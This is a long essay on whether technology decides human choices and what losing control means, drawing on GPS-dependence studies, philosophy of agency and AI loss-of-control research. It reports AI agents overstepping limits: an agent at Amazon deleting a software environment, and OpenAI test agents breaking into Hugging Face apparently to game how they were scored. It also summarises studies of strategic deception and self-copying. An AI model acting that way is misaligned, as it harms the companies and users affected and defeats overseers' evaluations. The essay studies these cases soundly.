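# Technology as the Agent Behind Human Choices, and Whether Humans Lose Control

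## The question, and what it means to be in control

People often say that technology decides how they live and that all they can do is adapt. Social theorists have argued over versions of this claim since the nineteenth century, and it has returned in the debate about artificial intelligence (AI), where researchers and governments worry that humans will lose control. Navigation apps are an everyday example. A woman uses one to drive to work, to the supermarket and to her friends. She types in a destination, the app displays a route, and she follows it. She rarely looks at a map or a road sign, and when the app shows a quicker route during the trip, she takes it. Someone watching her might well say that technology is in control.

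That remark conflates three claims. The first is that the app influences her choices, which is plainly true because she would take different roads without it. But road signs, traffic jams and a passenger's advice influence her too. The second, stronger claim is that she depends on the app, meaning that she would be much worse off without it. If she follows it every day out of convenience but can still find her way easily when the battery dies, it influences her but she does not depend on it. The strongest claim is that she has lost control, meaning that she has become lastingly less able to decide where to go or to get there. Dependence does not prove this, since a person with poor eyesight depends on glasses but has more control with them.

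Researchers who study satellite navigation (GPS) already measure reliance and dependence separately. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) gave drivers a scale for each in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, and their questionnaire is now the most widely used in the field, according to *Development of a self-report measure of GPS uses* (2024). The reliance scale has seven items on how often drivers use GPS in various situations. The dependence scale has thirteen items on matters such as feeling anxious when driving without it. A courier could score high on reliance and low on dependence. But the dependence scale measures how dependent drivers feel, and a driver can be wrong about how she would manage without GPS.

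### Technological determinism

Social theorists call the general form of this claim technological determinism, a family of views on which technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. Scholars usually trace the term to the American economist and sociologist Thorstein Veblen (1857–1929), but the idea is older. Karl Marx wrote in 1847 that the hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord and the steam-mill gives you society with the industrial capitalist, although his readers still disagree about whether he was a determinist.

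The definition has two parts, and either could be true without the other. The first is that technology develops according to an internal technical logic, mostly a search for efficiency, which inventors and engineers follow regardless of social relations. On this view, somebody would have built the driver's navigation app in roughly its present form whoever held power and whatever buyers wanted. The second is that once an invention is in use, habits, institutions and values change to fit it, sometimes after a delay that the sociologist William Ogburn called cultural lag. In the driver's case, her habits, her employer's expectations and perhaps the layout of her town come to fit the app.

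Someone could believe that companies chose to build navigation apps, and could have built them differently, but that the apps have still changed how people get around. Someone else could believe that the invention was inevitable but that each society will use it in its own way. Writers call determinism "soft" when it leaves room for social conditions to affect how people adopt and use a technology, and "hard" when it does not. Most historians of technology reject determinism, though few would deny that technologies have effects. The dispute is over how much people can still direct a technology's development and effects.

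Whether technological determinism is true does not settle whether people have lost control. A society could reorganise itself around a technology and become better at getting what its members want. To tell whether its members have lost control, one needs to know what control is.

### What it takes to be in control

Much of the writing on loss of control never defines control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A goal is a state of the world, or a range of states, that someone wants. Travelling faster than light is not a plausible goal, and nobody can reliably win the lottery without cheating. Nobody controls the sunrise either, because it happens whatever people do. How plausible a goal must be, and how reliably it must be achieved, depends on the case. Arriving on time nineteen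 days out of twenty may be reliable enough for a commuter but not for an ambulance driver.

On this account, control is mainly the ability to set goals and achieve them, rather than power over some other thing. Chin and colleagues give the example of a farmer who has a great harvest but cannot cook, and so stays hungry. They separate the entity that sets the goals (the driver) from the system that achieves them (the car, the roads, the app and the driver's own skills). The driver need not understand the app or command it in detail, but she must be able to decide where to go and get there, which means meeting four requirements.

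A person in control must be able to set goals and change them when circumstances change. Goals form a hierarchy. People choose a route to reach a place, and they want to reach it for some larger purpose, such as a holiday. Chin and colleagues describe a tourist who meets heavy traffic on the way to the airport and can take another road, book a later flight, go home and leave the next day, or call off the trip because of a storm at the destination. In each case the tourist gives up a lower goal to save a higher one. A tourist who insists on the original road misses the flight and loses the holiday. A navigation app can help by detecting the traffic and proposing another road at once.

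It could also narrow a driver's goals. Suppose the woman used to like driving home along the river, but after some years of following the quickest route she no longer thinks of the river road. She gets home as reliably as ever, but she has lost one of her goals without deciding to give it up. Chin and colleagues call such gradual changes goal shift. Their own example is a research community that starts out wanting to publish good work and ends up wanting to publish as much as possible.

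Achieving a goal also takes a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. The driver has to find out where she is and what lies ahead, choose what to do, do it, and then check what has changed. With the app on, satellite signals and traffic data replace much of her own sensing and software selects the route, but she still steers, brakes and watches for children in the road. The loop can break at any point. Low sun can blind a driver, a driver who sees ice can fail to slow down, and brakes can give out. The app adds another weak spot, because an outdated map can direct her into a closed street, and if she has stopped reading signs she will notice late. Chin and colleagues cite a theorem from cybernetics, the study of regulation and feedback in machines and living things, which states that a good regulator must have a good model of what it regulates. With the app running, most of the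 model of the city is in the software, so how well the driver copes if the software fails depends partly on how much of the city she still knows herself.

The cyberneticist Ross Ashby argued in 1956 that a system can reach its goals only if it has enough different responses to meet the disturbances it faces. He called this requisite variety. A heating system that copes with ordinary winters may lack the power for a blizzard. Chin and colleagues distinguish intrinsic variety, what a system can do, from effective variety, what it will do in practice. A driver who knows a better route but follows the app anyway has lost only effective variety. If she could no longer find that route without the app, she would have lost some intrinsic variety as well.

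### Do drivers lose the capacity to find their way?

Dahmani and Bohbot looked for this second kind of loss in 50 regular drivers in Montreal, aged 19 to 35. In one task, the drivers explored a virtual maze of twelve paths, shown in pairs, and learned which path in each pair held an object. The researchers then changed the pairings. Drivers who had learned where an object lay in relation to several landmarks could still find it, but those who had memorised a rule, such as going left on seeing the pyramids, tended to go wrong. Following GPS instructions step by step is much like learning such rules. Drivers with more lifetime GPS experience had worse spatial memory when navigating unaided. About three years later, 13 of the 50 returned, and those who had used GPS more in the meantime showed a steeper decline in spatial memory.

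The heavier users had not turned to GPS because they felt they had a poor sense of direction, and Dahmani and Bohbot take this to suggest that GPS use caused the decline. The argument is fair, but it rests on only 13 people, who were not randomly assigned to drive with or without GPS. Later findings are more mixed. *Does global positioning system-based navigation dependency make your sense of direction poor?* (2022) found that people who depended heavily on GPS were no less accurate and no slower on spatial tasks than others, though their eye movements suggested a less efficient search. *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers* (2025) found that, among healthy older drivers, heavier users rated their own sense of direction lower but did not do worse on objective tests. These drivers may have formed their skills long before GPS became common, so the result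 does not rule out an effect on people who grew up with it.

*How is GPS used?* (2024) reviews several studies that link dependence on GPS to weaker navigation. People who depend on GPS may navigate worse because they get less practice, or weak navigators may rely on it more, and these explanations are hard to separate. Several experiments that Dahmani and Bohbot cite give firmer support to a narrower finding, that people who follow GPS along a route learn less about that route than people who use a map or no aid. So the woman in the example probably knows her city less well than she would have without the app, but whether her general ability to navigate has declined is an open question.

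Even a real decline in skill would not by itself mean a loss of control. Few people can still light a fire by rubbing sticks together, as Chin and colleagues remark, but matches have made people better at lighting fires. Control depends on what the driver and her tools can do together, across all the conditions she is likely to meet. On most days she can reach more places with the app than she could alone. But if the signal fails on an unfamiliar road, she may be worse off than a driver who never had the app.

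### Alignment, and two weaknesses of the definition

The remaining requirement is that the goals of the parts agree well enough with the goals of the whole. Chin and colleagues call two goals aligned when pursuing one helps to achieve the other, and misaligned when pursuing one puts the other at risk. The goals need to agree only where they affect each other. A delivery company has no reason to care whether its driver learns the guitar at home. But if it pays him a bonus for each barcode he scans at an address, his goal of earning the bonus can conflict with its goal of delivering parcels, because he can scan the code and keep the parcel. Similarly, the woman with the app could follow its directions successfully and still be serving somebody else's goal if the software minimised travel time while she cared more about a calm road, or if the app's operator took money for leading cars past certain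 shops.

Nobody meets all four requirements completely. Chin and colleagues conclude that absolute control does not exist and is not needed. A shepherd with a dog, for example, can move a flock without directing every sheep. They accept that on their definition people lose some control all the time, for example by missing a train. A reasonable objection is that this makes the term too broad to be useful, since the news that humans are losing control would then be no cause for alarm. A simple answer is to reserve "loss of control" for a lasting fall in the ability to set and achieve goals, and always to say whose ability has fallen. Missing a train would then not count, but a driver who can no longer reach an unfamiliar address without her phone, and who cannot count on her phone, has lost some control over where she goes.

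A harder problem is where the goals come from. Someone who reliably achieves goals that other people have planted in her seems to pass the test. Chin and colleagues treat such cases as misalignment within one person. For example, a man radicalised by online content may still want a peaceful society, and his new aims work against that older one. This approach works as long as the higher goals have survived. If they have changed too, the definition doesn't clearly settle whether the person is in control, and one has to ask separately whether the person's choices are still their own.

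### Two meanings of "loss of control"

In AI safety research, "loss of control" usually has a narrower meaning. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), use it for situations in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer an AI system's behaviour. The International AI Safety Report's wording, which appears in *Signals in the Noise* (2026), is more drastic: AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". There is no standard definition. Stix and colleagues, in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), reviewed the definitions in use and looked for a substitute in fields such as aviation and nuclear safety, but did not find one that policymakers could readily act on.

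All these versions are about human control over a machine, whereas the definition by Chin and colleagues is about humans' control over their own affairs. This difference came up in writing about technology long before current AI. Elkus (2019), in *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem*, contrasts the mathematician Norbert Wiener with the political theorist Langdon Winner. Wiener worried that a machine able to learn could outplay its designer. Winner worried that people would come to depend on technologies until they had no real say over them, which could happen without any machine rebelling or scheming.

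With the navigation app, either kind of loss can happen without the other. Even if the app works as its developers intend and they can correct it or switch it off whenever they like, a driver who has let her own skills go and has no other way to find her route can be helpless when the signal drops. If the developers can no longer correct the software and it produces absurd routes, a driver who reads the signs can still ignore it and get home.

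Real cases show that people can lose control of a technology or of their own affairs while largely keeping control of the other. Chin and colleagues recount that between 2013 and 2019, authorities in the Netherlands used software to pick out "high-risk" benefit applicants, and thousands of families were falsely accused of fraud. The authorities ran the software and could have stopped using it, but a falsely accused family loses much of its power to plan its own life. In 2022, an Air Canada chatbot promised a passenger a discount that went against the airline's policy. The airline had failed, in a small way, to control its own system, but this hardly affected its ability to run an airline.

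Passive loss of control, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight of AI, falls between the two meanings. Several authors distinguish it from active loss of control, in which an AI system works against human oversight, for instance in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025). In the passive case, competition or trust leads people to hand over decisions, which become so complex that stepping back in is no longer practical. This still concerns oversight of AI, but the AI system does not have to resist anyone.

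Uuk and colleagues examined 19 studies of properties that could let an AI system escape control, such as strategic deception and the ability to copy itself, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible". By this they mean that supporting evidence exists but comes from tests with serious limitations, many of them in artificial settings, not that the danger is improbable. They covered systems available up to mid-2025, which newer ones have since overtaken, and left out the passive form of losing control. Their verdict is therefore weak evidence either way on whether people are losing control in the broader sense.

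### Whose control, and how much of it

Loss of control also comes in degrees. Stix and colleagues sort cases by how severe the harm is and how hard it is to stop. They call a minor and reversible event a deviation, a severe one that people can still contain with difficulty a bounded loss of control, and a severe and permanent one a strict loss of control. Chin and colleagues also stress recovery. They report that in December 2025 an AI agent at Amazon's cloud service deleted and rewrote an entire software environment, causing an outage of more than 13 hours. Until it ended, this was a loss of control in both senses for Amazon and for the customers who relied on the service.

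One party can lose control while another keeps or gains it. Chin and colleagues therefore ask of every case who is in control, and at what level. The level can be the individual, a coordinated group (a company, government or other organisation) or humanity as a whole.

Suppose the woman with the app takes a job at a delivery company, which sets her route and schedule through the same phone. The company can now meet its goal of timely deliveries more reliably. She has less say over her route than she had as a private driver, although she still decides how to drive it. She may feel as if the app is in charge, but managers chose what it should optimise and could choose otherwise. When technology seems to make a person's decisions, other people may be making them through it. If the drivers form a union and win back some discretion, control shifts again, possibly without any change in the technology.

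Some arrangements also arise without anyone in particular deciding on them. Suppose navigation apps send thousands of drivers down the same residential street because it saves each of them two minutes. The residents lose their quiet street, and the town loses some of its ability to plan its traffic, unless it can respond by closing the road or changing the rules.

Humanity as a whole is the hardest case. It has no central authority and no agreed list of aims, and nobody designed a control loop for it. Its goals, if it has any, emerge from what billions of people and their institutions want and do. Chin and colleagues nevertheless think it can sometimes act as if it were in control, and their best example is the ozone layer. Scientists detected that the layer was thinning, governments agreed to ban the chemicals responsible, the bans took effect, and the layer has been slowly recovering. One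 success may not show a general ability, but it does show that sensing, deciding and intervening can work on a global scale, so people have some control at that level that they could lose.

Under this definition of control, the everyday remark that technology is in charge raises several separate questions. Can a technology be an agent at all, acting on its surroundings in pursuit of its own goals? If not, how do technologies spread when nobody seems to have chosen them, and how much of that is due to competition between the people who adopt them? When does reliance on a technology become too hard to undo? Is a choice still a person's own after a feed or an AI system has shaped it? Do people act differently once they describe technology as making the decisions? Some critics also hold that humanity never had control, which would make it hard to say what it could now lose.

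## Whether a technology can be an agent

An agent acts on its surroundings in pursuit of its own goals. A driver who complains that her app sent her the long way round is speaking of the app as an agent. A landslide could also force her to take a longer route, but it isn't an agent because it has no goals. Writers who treat technology as an agent, or come close to it, do so at two scales. The sociologist Jacques Ellul and the journalist Kevin Kelly wrote about technology as a whole, while the philosophers Bruno Latour and Peter-Paul Verbeek wrote about particular things, such as a gun or a medical scanner. Conclusions about particular things may not apply to technology as a whole.

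### Technology with a course of its own

Ellul (1912–1994) gave the best-known account of technology as a force that follows its own course, in *The Technological Society*, first published in French in 1954. He wrote more about what he called technique than about machines. By technique he meant all the methods that people arrive at by reasoning and judge by their efficiency, in any field from surgery to propaganda. He argued that once people can measure which method is most efficient, they no longer really choose, because the measurement determines which one they use. New methods also create new problems, which people solve with more methods, so technique grows without anyone directing it. He thought morality and politics could not restrain it, because people come to judge them by their efficiency too. Ellul compared people to a coin in a slot machine, which starts the mechanism but takes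 no part in its operation.

Ellul did not think the outcome was certain. In a foreword to the American edition he wrote that his forecast would fail if enough people recognised the threat to their freedom and decided to change course. That is hard to reconcile with his image of the coin in the slot machine. His argument also has a gap at the start, because a method can be efficient only relative to an aim. A farmer may want the largest harvest per hectare, per hour of work or per litre of fuel, and each aim may favour a different method. Measurement can identify the best method only after somebody has chosen the aim. Ellul could answer that in practice the same few aims, such as low cost and high speed, nearly always prevail. If so, competition between the people who hold those aims probably explains it, without technique needing a will of its own.

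The political theorist Langdon Winner was more cautious. His *Autonomous Technology* (1977) examines the fear of runaway technology as a theme in political thought. Winner took the idea seriously because it casts doubt on comfortable beliefs, such as the belief that people best understand what they have made and have it firmly under control. One can share these doubts without thinking that machines have a will. Winner also described "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their aims to suit the means they have.

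In *Organic Necessity*, Baird (2000) tells a story that fits this description, though to make a different point. In the late 1940s Henry Chauncey, the first president of the Educational Testing Service in the United States, worked with a Harvard psychologist on a test that would give a more general picture of a person than the Scholastic Aptitude Test did. People had to mark the new test, whereas a machine could mark the old kind. Chauncey gave up the project in January 1950, calling its methods laborious and subjective. He wrote that he was less interested in understanding each individual completely than in measuring some factors that would help to predict success. The grading machine made one kind of knowledge about applicants much easier to obtain than another, and this probably influenced what the organisation tried to find out. But the machine had no aims, and Chauncey made the decision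 and gave his reasons for it.

Winner also noticed how much the word "technology" had come to cover. He quotes a 1909 Webster's dictionary that defined it as "industrial science", and a 1961 one that defined it as all the means by which a people provides itself with the objects of material culture. He thought even the later definition was too narrow for how people were using the word. When one noun covers tools, methods and organisations, people can easily treat it as the name of a single powerful thing. The historian Leo Marx later wrote about this danger.

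In *What Technology Wants* (2010), Kelly calls the whole interconnected system of technologies the technium and argues that it evolves much as life does. By its "wants" he means tendencies, such as those towards greater complexity and diversity, and he does not claim that the technium is conscious. His evidence is that inventors often arrive at the same invention independently at about the same time. The biologist Jerry Coyne objected that biological evolution is not deterministic and depends on chance, as Zimmerman (2026) recounts in an essay for *Palladium* magazine. Zimmerman adds that an evolving process can have emergent properties without being an organism. Simultaneous inventions are evidence that some inventions become likely once the necessary parts and knowledge exist, but an outcome can be likely without anything wanting it, as when a river reaches the sea.

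In *The autonomy of technology*, the philosopher Joseph Pitt (1987) argued against Ellul that anyone who speaks of technology's autonomy has taken a fundamentally wrong approach to the subject. In a later book, which Baird reviews, Pitt defined technology as "humanity at work" and described it as a cycle of decisions. People meet a problem and use what they know to decide what to do about it. They may then build something that transforms materials, as a refinery turns crude oil into gasoline. If they dislike the result, they have a new problem and decide again. Baird remarks that under this definition a clock ticking in his empty office would not count as technology, while his writing a philosophy paper would. Despite such odd consequences, the definition makes clear that people make every decision in the cycle.

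Baird replies that people can make all the decisions and still have little choice. When he learned to type in 1970, he had to learn the qwerty keyboard. Offices had needed one standard so that any typist could use any machine, and by then there were so many qwerty typewriters and trained typists that switching would have cost too much. Other people's needs and much older choices had limited his own. Baird grants that no autonomous monster forced the keyboard on anyone. Pitt's view that only people decide is compatible with Baird's view that nobody was in a position to decide the overall result.

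### Guns, speed bumps and scanners

The gun is the usual example at the scale of single objects. The American National Rifle Association maintains that guns don't kill people, people kill people. *On Guns and other Devices* contrasts this with the view that a society in which guns circulate freely differs from one that strictly controls them. Latour thought it was a mistake to attribute a killing to the gun or the person alone, because he saw the two as acting together. In *Pandora's Hope* (1999), he considers an angry man who wanted only to hurt someone but, with a gun in his hand, now wants to kill. The gun has changed what the man can do and perhaps what he wants. The man has also changed the gun, which did nothing while it was in its drawer.

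Latour's other well-known example is a speed bump on a university campus. A road sign relies on drivers' concern for the students, but a bump makes them slow down to protect their suspension. Engineers have in effect delegated a police officer's job to the bump, which works even when the people who ordered it are absent. Latour counted anything that makes a difference to what happens as an actor. He often used the word "actant" so that readers would not picture a human being, and he did not claim that objects think.

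Latour's use of "actor" helps sociologists remember to include objects in their explanations, and it works well for that purpose. But it also makes a landslide an actor. If being an actor only means making a difference, then the fact that technologies are actors is no reason to think they decide anything. Latour's own account of the speed bump includes many engineers, officials and lawmakers, and the bump continues to put their wishes into effect.

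Verbeek developed a related view, which he calls mediation, in *Moralizing Technology* (2011). One of his main examples is the ultrasound scan in pregnancy. The scan shows the foetus as a separate figure on a screen and lets doctors measure it against a norm, so parents may come to see it as a possible patient. If the scan reveals a risk of serious disease, they face a decision about the pregnancy that earlier generations did not face. Refusing the scan is now a decision too. The scanner has changed what the parents perceive and what they have to choose between, though it has no intentions in the human sense. Verbeek does not think this abolishes their freedom. He argues that nobody has ever made choices free of all influences, and that people are free to the extent that they can take a stance towards what influences them.

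Critics reply that the only values and goals involved belong to people. Heyndels observes that philosophers rarely defend this position explicitly, but Pitt (2014) does so in *"Guns Don't Kill, People Kill"*. On this view, a technology is morally neutral and only its uses are good or bad, since someone can use the same knife to murder an innocent person or to peel an orange for a starving one. Pitt challenges his opponents to show that talk of values in an object is more than a figure of speech.

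The usual answer is that designers build purposes into things. Winner argued in a 1980 essay that the New York planner Robert Moses had made certain overpasses on Long Island too low for buses, to keep the poor and Black people who relied on them away from a public beach. Later scholars have disputed the history. Even if Winner was right, the purpose was Moses's, and the bridges only made it last. Pitt's opponents may well be right that objects are not neutral, since a missile suits some purposes much better than others, but the missile still has no purpose of its own. Brey (2014) offers the useful term "moral factors" for the parts of an arrangement that have moral implications, whether people, animals or artefacts. He prefers this to attributing moral agency to artefacts.

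### Computers and moral agency

In *Computer systems*, the philosopher Deborah Johnson (2006) applies the argument to computers, which do far more by themselves than a bridge does. She starts from the standard philosophical account of action, in which an agent's beliefs, desires and intention to act cause its body to do something, with an effect that can help or harm somebody. Computers meet most of this account. For example, a change inside one can turn off a life-support machine and so harm a patient. But in Johnson's view, computers lack an intention that arises from freedom. She imagines two men, John and Jack, who have identical beliefs and desires about a woman called Mary, but only John shoots her. The difference is that John formed the intention to shoot, which Johnson takes to be an exercise of his freedom.

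Johnson does not conclude that computers are morally neutral. She thinks moral judgment should cover the designer, the device and the user together. If a landmine kills a child many years after a battle, nobody intended to kill that child, but somebody designed the mine to explode under pressure from any source, and soldiers put it in the field. She extends this to a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, infects them and learns as it goes. In time, neither its designer nor its user may know exactly what it is doing. Johnson takes this to mean that the people who made and launched the program took a risk, not that it became an independent agent.

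Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders had defended the opposite view in 2004. They argued that whether something counts as an agent depends on the level at which one describes it. At a suitable level, a system that interacts with its surroundings, changes its own state and adapts its rules can qualify even if it has no mind. Johnson objects that levels of description that leave out the designers and users are the wrong ones for this question. But she concedes that some computers may be non-deterministic and says there is no way of knowing whether this resembles human freedom. Her conclusion that computers can never be independent moral agents goes further than this concession allows. She is also writing only about moral agency. A cat stalking a mouse has a goal of its own but isn't morally responsible for what it does, and a computer might be an agent in that sense even if Johnson is right about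 morality.

### Speaking as if a thing had wants

The philosopher Daniel Dennett showed how people can say that a thing wants something without first settling whether this is literally true. One can predict what a thing will do from the laws of physics, or by assuming that it will work as designed, as people do when they trust an alarm clock to ring at seven. One can also take what Dennett called the intentional stance, which means treating the thing as if it had beliefs and desires, working out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and expecting it to do what would then be sensible. Someone playing chess against a computer cannot follow its circuits, but she can predict that it will take an undefended queen because it "wants" to win.

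The method can also add nothing to what we already know. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Dennett considers the theory that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. The theory correctly predicts that the lectern will not move, but everyone knew that already. So it makes sense to describe a thing as wanting something only if this predicts its behaviour better than a simpler description would. "Technology wants greater complexity" does poorly by this standard because it merely restates a trend and does little to predict which invention will come next.

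Dennett went further and held that if the intentional stance predicts a system's behaviour reliably and in rich detail, there is nothing more to having beliefs and desires. His critic John Searle insisted on a difference between really wanting something and behaving as if one did. An engineer can find the stance useful without taking sides. But the stance does not show whose goals a system is pursuing, since a chess computer, for example, tries to win because its programmers built it to.

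### A minimal test of agency

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde try to find a test for agency that does not depend on an observer's point of view. They start from a loose description of an agent as a system that does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, within an environment, and draw three conditions from it.

An agent must be a distinct individual. A desk, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because somebody finds it convenient to group them. A living cell, by contrast, produces and repairs the membrane that separates it from its surroundings. If every individual needed an observer to mark it off, that observer would need another observer, and so on without end.

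It must also be an active source of what happens between it and its environment. Barandiaran and colleagues looked at two obvious ways to measure this and found exceptions to both. One could ask who supplies the energy, but a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work and is still acting. One could look for statistical influence, but a person diving off a cliff and a person falling off it move in almost the same way. They settled on the idea that an agent changes the conditions of the interaction. Let S be the state of the system, E the state of the environment, and Q the conditions under which they affect each other. Two equations describe how they change together:

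dS/dt = F(S, E; Q)

dE/dt = G(S, E; Q)

These are symmetrical, because each side responds to the other. A third equation breaks the symmetry:

Δp = H(S)

Here p is part of the conditions Q, and the system's own state changes p during some limited period. Before the dive, the diver stands on solid ground. Her muscles then change her relation to the cliff edge, and gravity pulls her down. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that the modeller often decides what to treat as a condition and what to treat as an ordinary variable, so some of the judgement is still left to the observer.

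Finally, an agent must regulate its activity by norms of its own. The tremors of Parkinson's disease come from the person's own body, but they are not actions because they serve no goal. An agent's norms are standards it can fail to meet, unlike the law of gravity, which a planet cannot break. For the simplest organisms, the standard is staying alive. A bacterium that swims towards food meets all three conditions. When a mother cat warms her kitten, the kitten is an individual with something at stake, but only the mother is acting.

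The test does not require life, since Barandiaran and colleagues leave room for other self-sustaining networks, such as networks of social habits. But they exclude systems that only satisfy norms from outside, such as those that optimise a function somebody else has fixed. This exclusion is the part of the test that matters most for machines and is easiest to attack. Dennett imagined a robot built to keep him alive in cold storage for centuries, which must find energy, avoid danger and deal with other robots without instructions. He argued that if the robot's goals are not really its own because they came from its builder, then human goals are not really people's own either, since natural selection shaped those goals to spread genes. Barandiaran and colleagues have a partial answer, because they allow a norm to come from outside, as social norms do, so long as the individual internalises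 it and is affected by success or failure.

### A speed bump and a feed

The speed bump meets none of the conditions. It is a solid lump, but it does not maintain itself, and road workers have to mend it when it cracks. It changes how people drive, but only by staying still while cars drive over it. If drivers ignore it, the council has failed to get what it wanted, but the bump has no goal of its own to fail at.

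A feed-ranking system, the software that selects and orders the posts each user sees on a social network, is a stronger candidate for agency. It affects its interaction with users by changing what they see, recording how they respond and adjusting the next selection without waiting for an employee's approval, so it arguably meets the activity condition. It is less clear that the system is an individual. Its code, data and servers form one system mainly because a company runs them together for a purpose, and the company could split or merge them at any time.

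The system fails most clearly on norms. The company chooses what it should maximise, such as the time people spend in the app, and this is the kind of external function that Barandiaran and colleagues exclude. The software may still reach its target in ways nobody at the company foresaw, perhaps by learning that angry posts keep people reading. Describing the system as "wanting" people to be angry could then predict its behaviour well. But if the company changed the target to something that calm posts served better, the supposed want would disappear, and the software would not resist the change.

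### AI agents

The word "agent" is closer to literal for an AI agent of 2026 than for any other technology discussed here. Such a system is usually a language model, which is software trained on huge amounts of text, running in a loop with tools such as a web browser. It breaks a user's task into steps, carries one out, checks the result, and then continues or tries something else. It easily meets the condition about activity, and the intentional stance is often the only practical way to predict what it will do, because nobody has written out the steps in advance.

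The other conditions are harder to judge. An agent at work keeps a record of what it has done, which guides what it does next, so it can be identified as a process with a history. But many agents may run on the same model at once, so it is unclear whether the individual is the model, the running copy or a group of copies. An agent also doesn't produce or repair the hardware it runs on. As for norms, the user sets the task, and the developer's training shapes how the agent pursues it. Failure during training changes the model, though the developer decides what counts as failure. After training, an agent usually loses nothing by failing. It therefore falls short of agency on a strict reading of the test, but it could qualify if a norm can become a system's own through training.

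In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI traced the attack to them about a week later, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them.

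The agents pursued an aim over many steps, and METR could explain the attack by naming that aim, much as one explains a burglary. That makes it wrong to describe the attack as merely the effect of a tool. But the incident doesn't settle whether the aim was the agents' own. They may have cared about the scoring only because they were in a test that scored them. A courier who scans a barcode for the bonus and keeps the parcel is also responding to a reward that somebody else set up, but he wants the money for his life outside the job. The agents aren't known to have wanted the score for anything outside the test. It is also unclear whether 700 agents attacked Hugging Face or one group did.

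Whether a technology is an agent is a separate question from who is responsible for what it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* describes the philosopher Andreas Matthias's argument that there is a growing "responsibility gap". The less people can directly control a complex technology, he argues, the less reasonable it is to hold them responsible for what it does. By contrast, Johnson's view of the learning program implies that somebody who launches a system she cannot predict is responsible for taking that risk. The gap looks narrower in the Hugging Face case than in many others, because OpenAI both developed the agents and ran the test. It is still unclear how much the company could have foreseen and whether its precautions were reasonable. Deciding that the agents really acted would not settle this, just as a dog's owner may be to blame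 for a bite even though the dog is an agent.

### From one system to all of technology

Technology as a whole does worse on the test than a single AI agent. Barandiaran and colleagues define a self-sustaining system as a network of processes that depend on and enable one another. This gives Kelly's technium some claim to be an individual, since trucks need roads, roads need machinery, and machinery needs steel that trucks deliver. But people drive, repair and pay for all of this, and without them the network would run down. If people belong to the network, then the individual is something like human society with its tools. Humans are then part of whatever is deciding, so it no longer makes sense to say that technology decides and humans adapt.

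Smaller combinations of people and machines are more plausible candidates. Tomczyk argues in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that the approach of Barandiaran and colleagues, unlike one based on intentions, can show that systems with humans as elements, such as human-machine systems and groups, are autonomous agents. A company, for example, keeps itself going by replacing staff and equipment, changes its dealings with customers and suppliers, and can go bankrupt. If a company counts as an agent, a worker who says that the system decided her shifts may be right that there is an agent, but that agent is her employer.

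Technology as a whole also does not act at any particular point. Firms, governments, inventors and perhaps some AI systems act, and "technology" is a name for much of what results. It is hard to say what would count as failure for technology as a whole. When steamships replaced sailing ships, one technology lost and another gained, and it would be strange to ask whether technology itself had succeeded. Ellul might propose efficiency as the norm, but someone would still have to say what the efficiency is for.

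Even if everyone agreed that the agents at Hugging Face acted in the fullest sense, it would not follow that technology decides human history. A traffic jam is not an agent, even though every driver in it is. AI agents working for different owners pursue different goals and may work against each other, as when one attacks a network and another defends it. An agent can also be too weak to decide much, as most animals are. The claim that technology decides history would become more plausible if AI systems came to make most decisions about research, investment and law, and people could no longer overrule them. Even then, those particular systems would be deciding, rather than technology in general, and one could ask who had built them and what they were trying to achieve.

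People can lose control even when no agent takes it from them. An epidemic has no goals, but it can still force schools to close and bring down governments. A technology could spread in a similar way if many people each had good reason to adopt it and little power to stop others from doing so.

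## How competition spreads technologies that nobody decided on

An American farmer in the 1920s could buy a tractor or keep his horses. If he kept them, a neighbour with a tractor could work more land with fewer workers, sell grain more cheaply and, after a few bad years, buy him out. By the 1960s few working horses remained on American farms. Each farmer had made his own decision, but nobody had decided that farming as a whole should do without horses, and those who wanted it to stay the same had no way to keep it that way.

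Groups such as farms, companies and states compete with each other and differ in the technologies they adopt. Some technologies help their users get rich or win wars. The groups that do well expand, conquer their rivals or attract imitators, and so their technology spreads. This can happen even though technology has no goals of its own. In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe called this process military-economic adaptationism. He thought that scholars mostly used "technological determinism" as a label for views they wanted to dismiss, and he proposed competition as the mechanism that could make a version of it true.

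In his view, whether determinism holds depends largely on scale. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could slowly lose influence to AI, summarises his position as being that economic and military competition limit what can happen at a large scale, even though everyone is free for a while to make uncompetitive choices. A biographer of the farmer might find a bank loan, a bad back and a favourite horse, and conclude that he could easily have decided differently, but a historian comparing 1920 with 1970 could leave these details out. Insurers can similarly predict roughly how many houses will burn down this year, but not which ones.

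The technology that wins may not be the one people like best. MacInnes and colleagues (2024) write that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory". They argue that an invention can seem beneficial and still make people worse off, because it makes unequal states more competitive. Governments can end up competing this way without wanting to dominate anyone. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) points out that states have no central authority above them and cannot count on help, so each relies on its own strength for security, and its growing power may alarm its rivals.

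Competition limits people's choices to a degree that depends on how fierce it is and on its rules. Carmakers build different cars where buyers can sue over dangerous ones, so voters and courts influence which cars succeed without designing any of them. The historian Alex Roland denies that particular technologies are inevitable, even in military competition. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) cites his *War and Technology* (2016) for the view that people can resist the historical forces behind these technologies.

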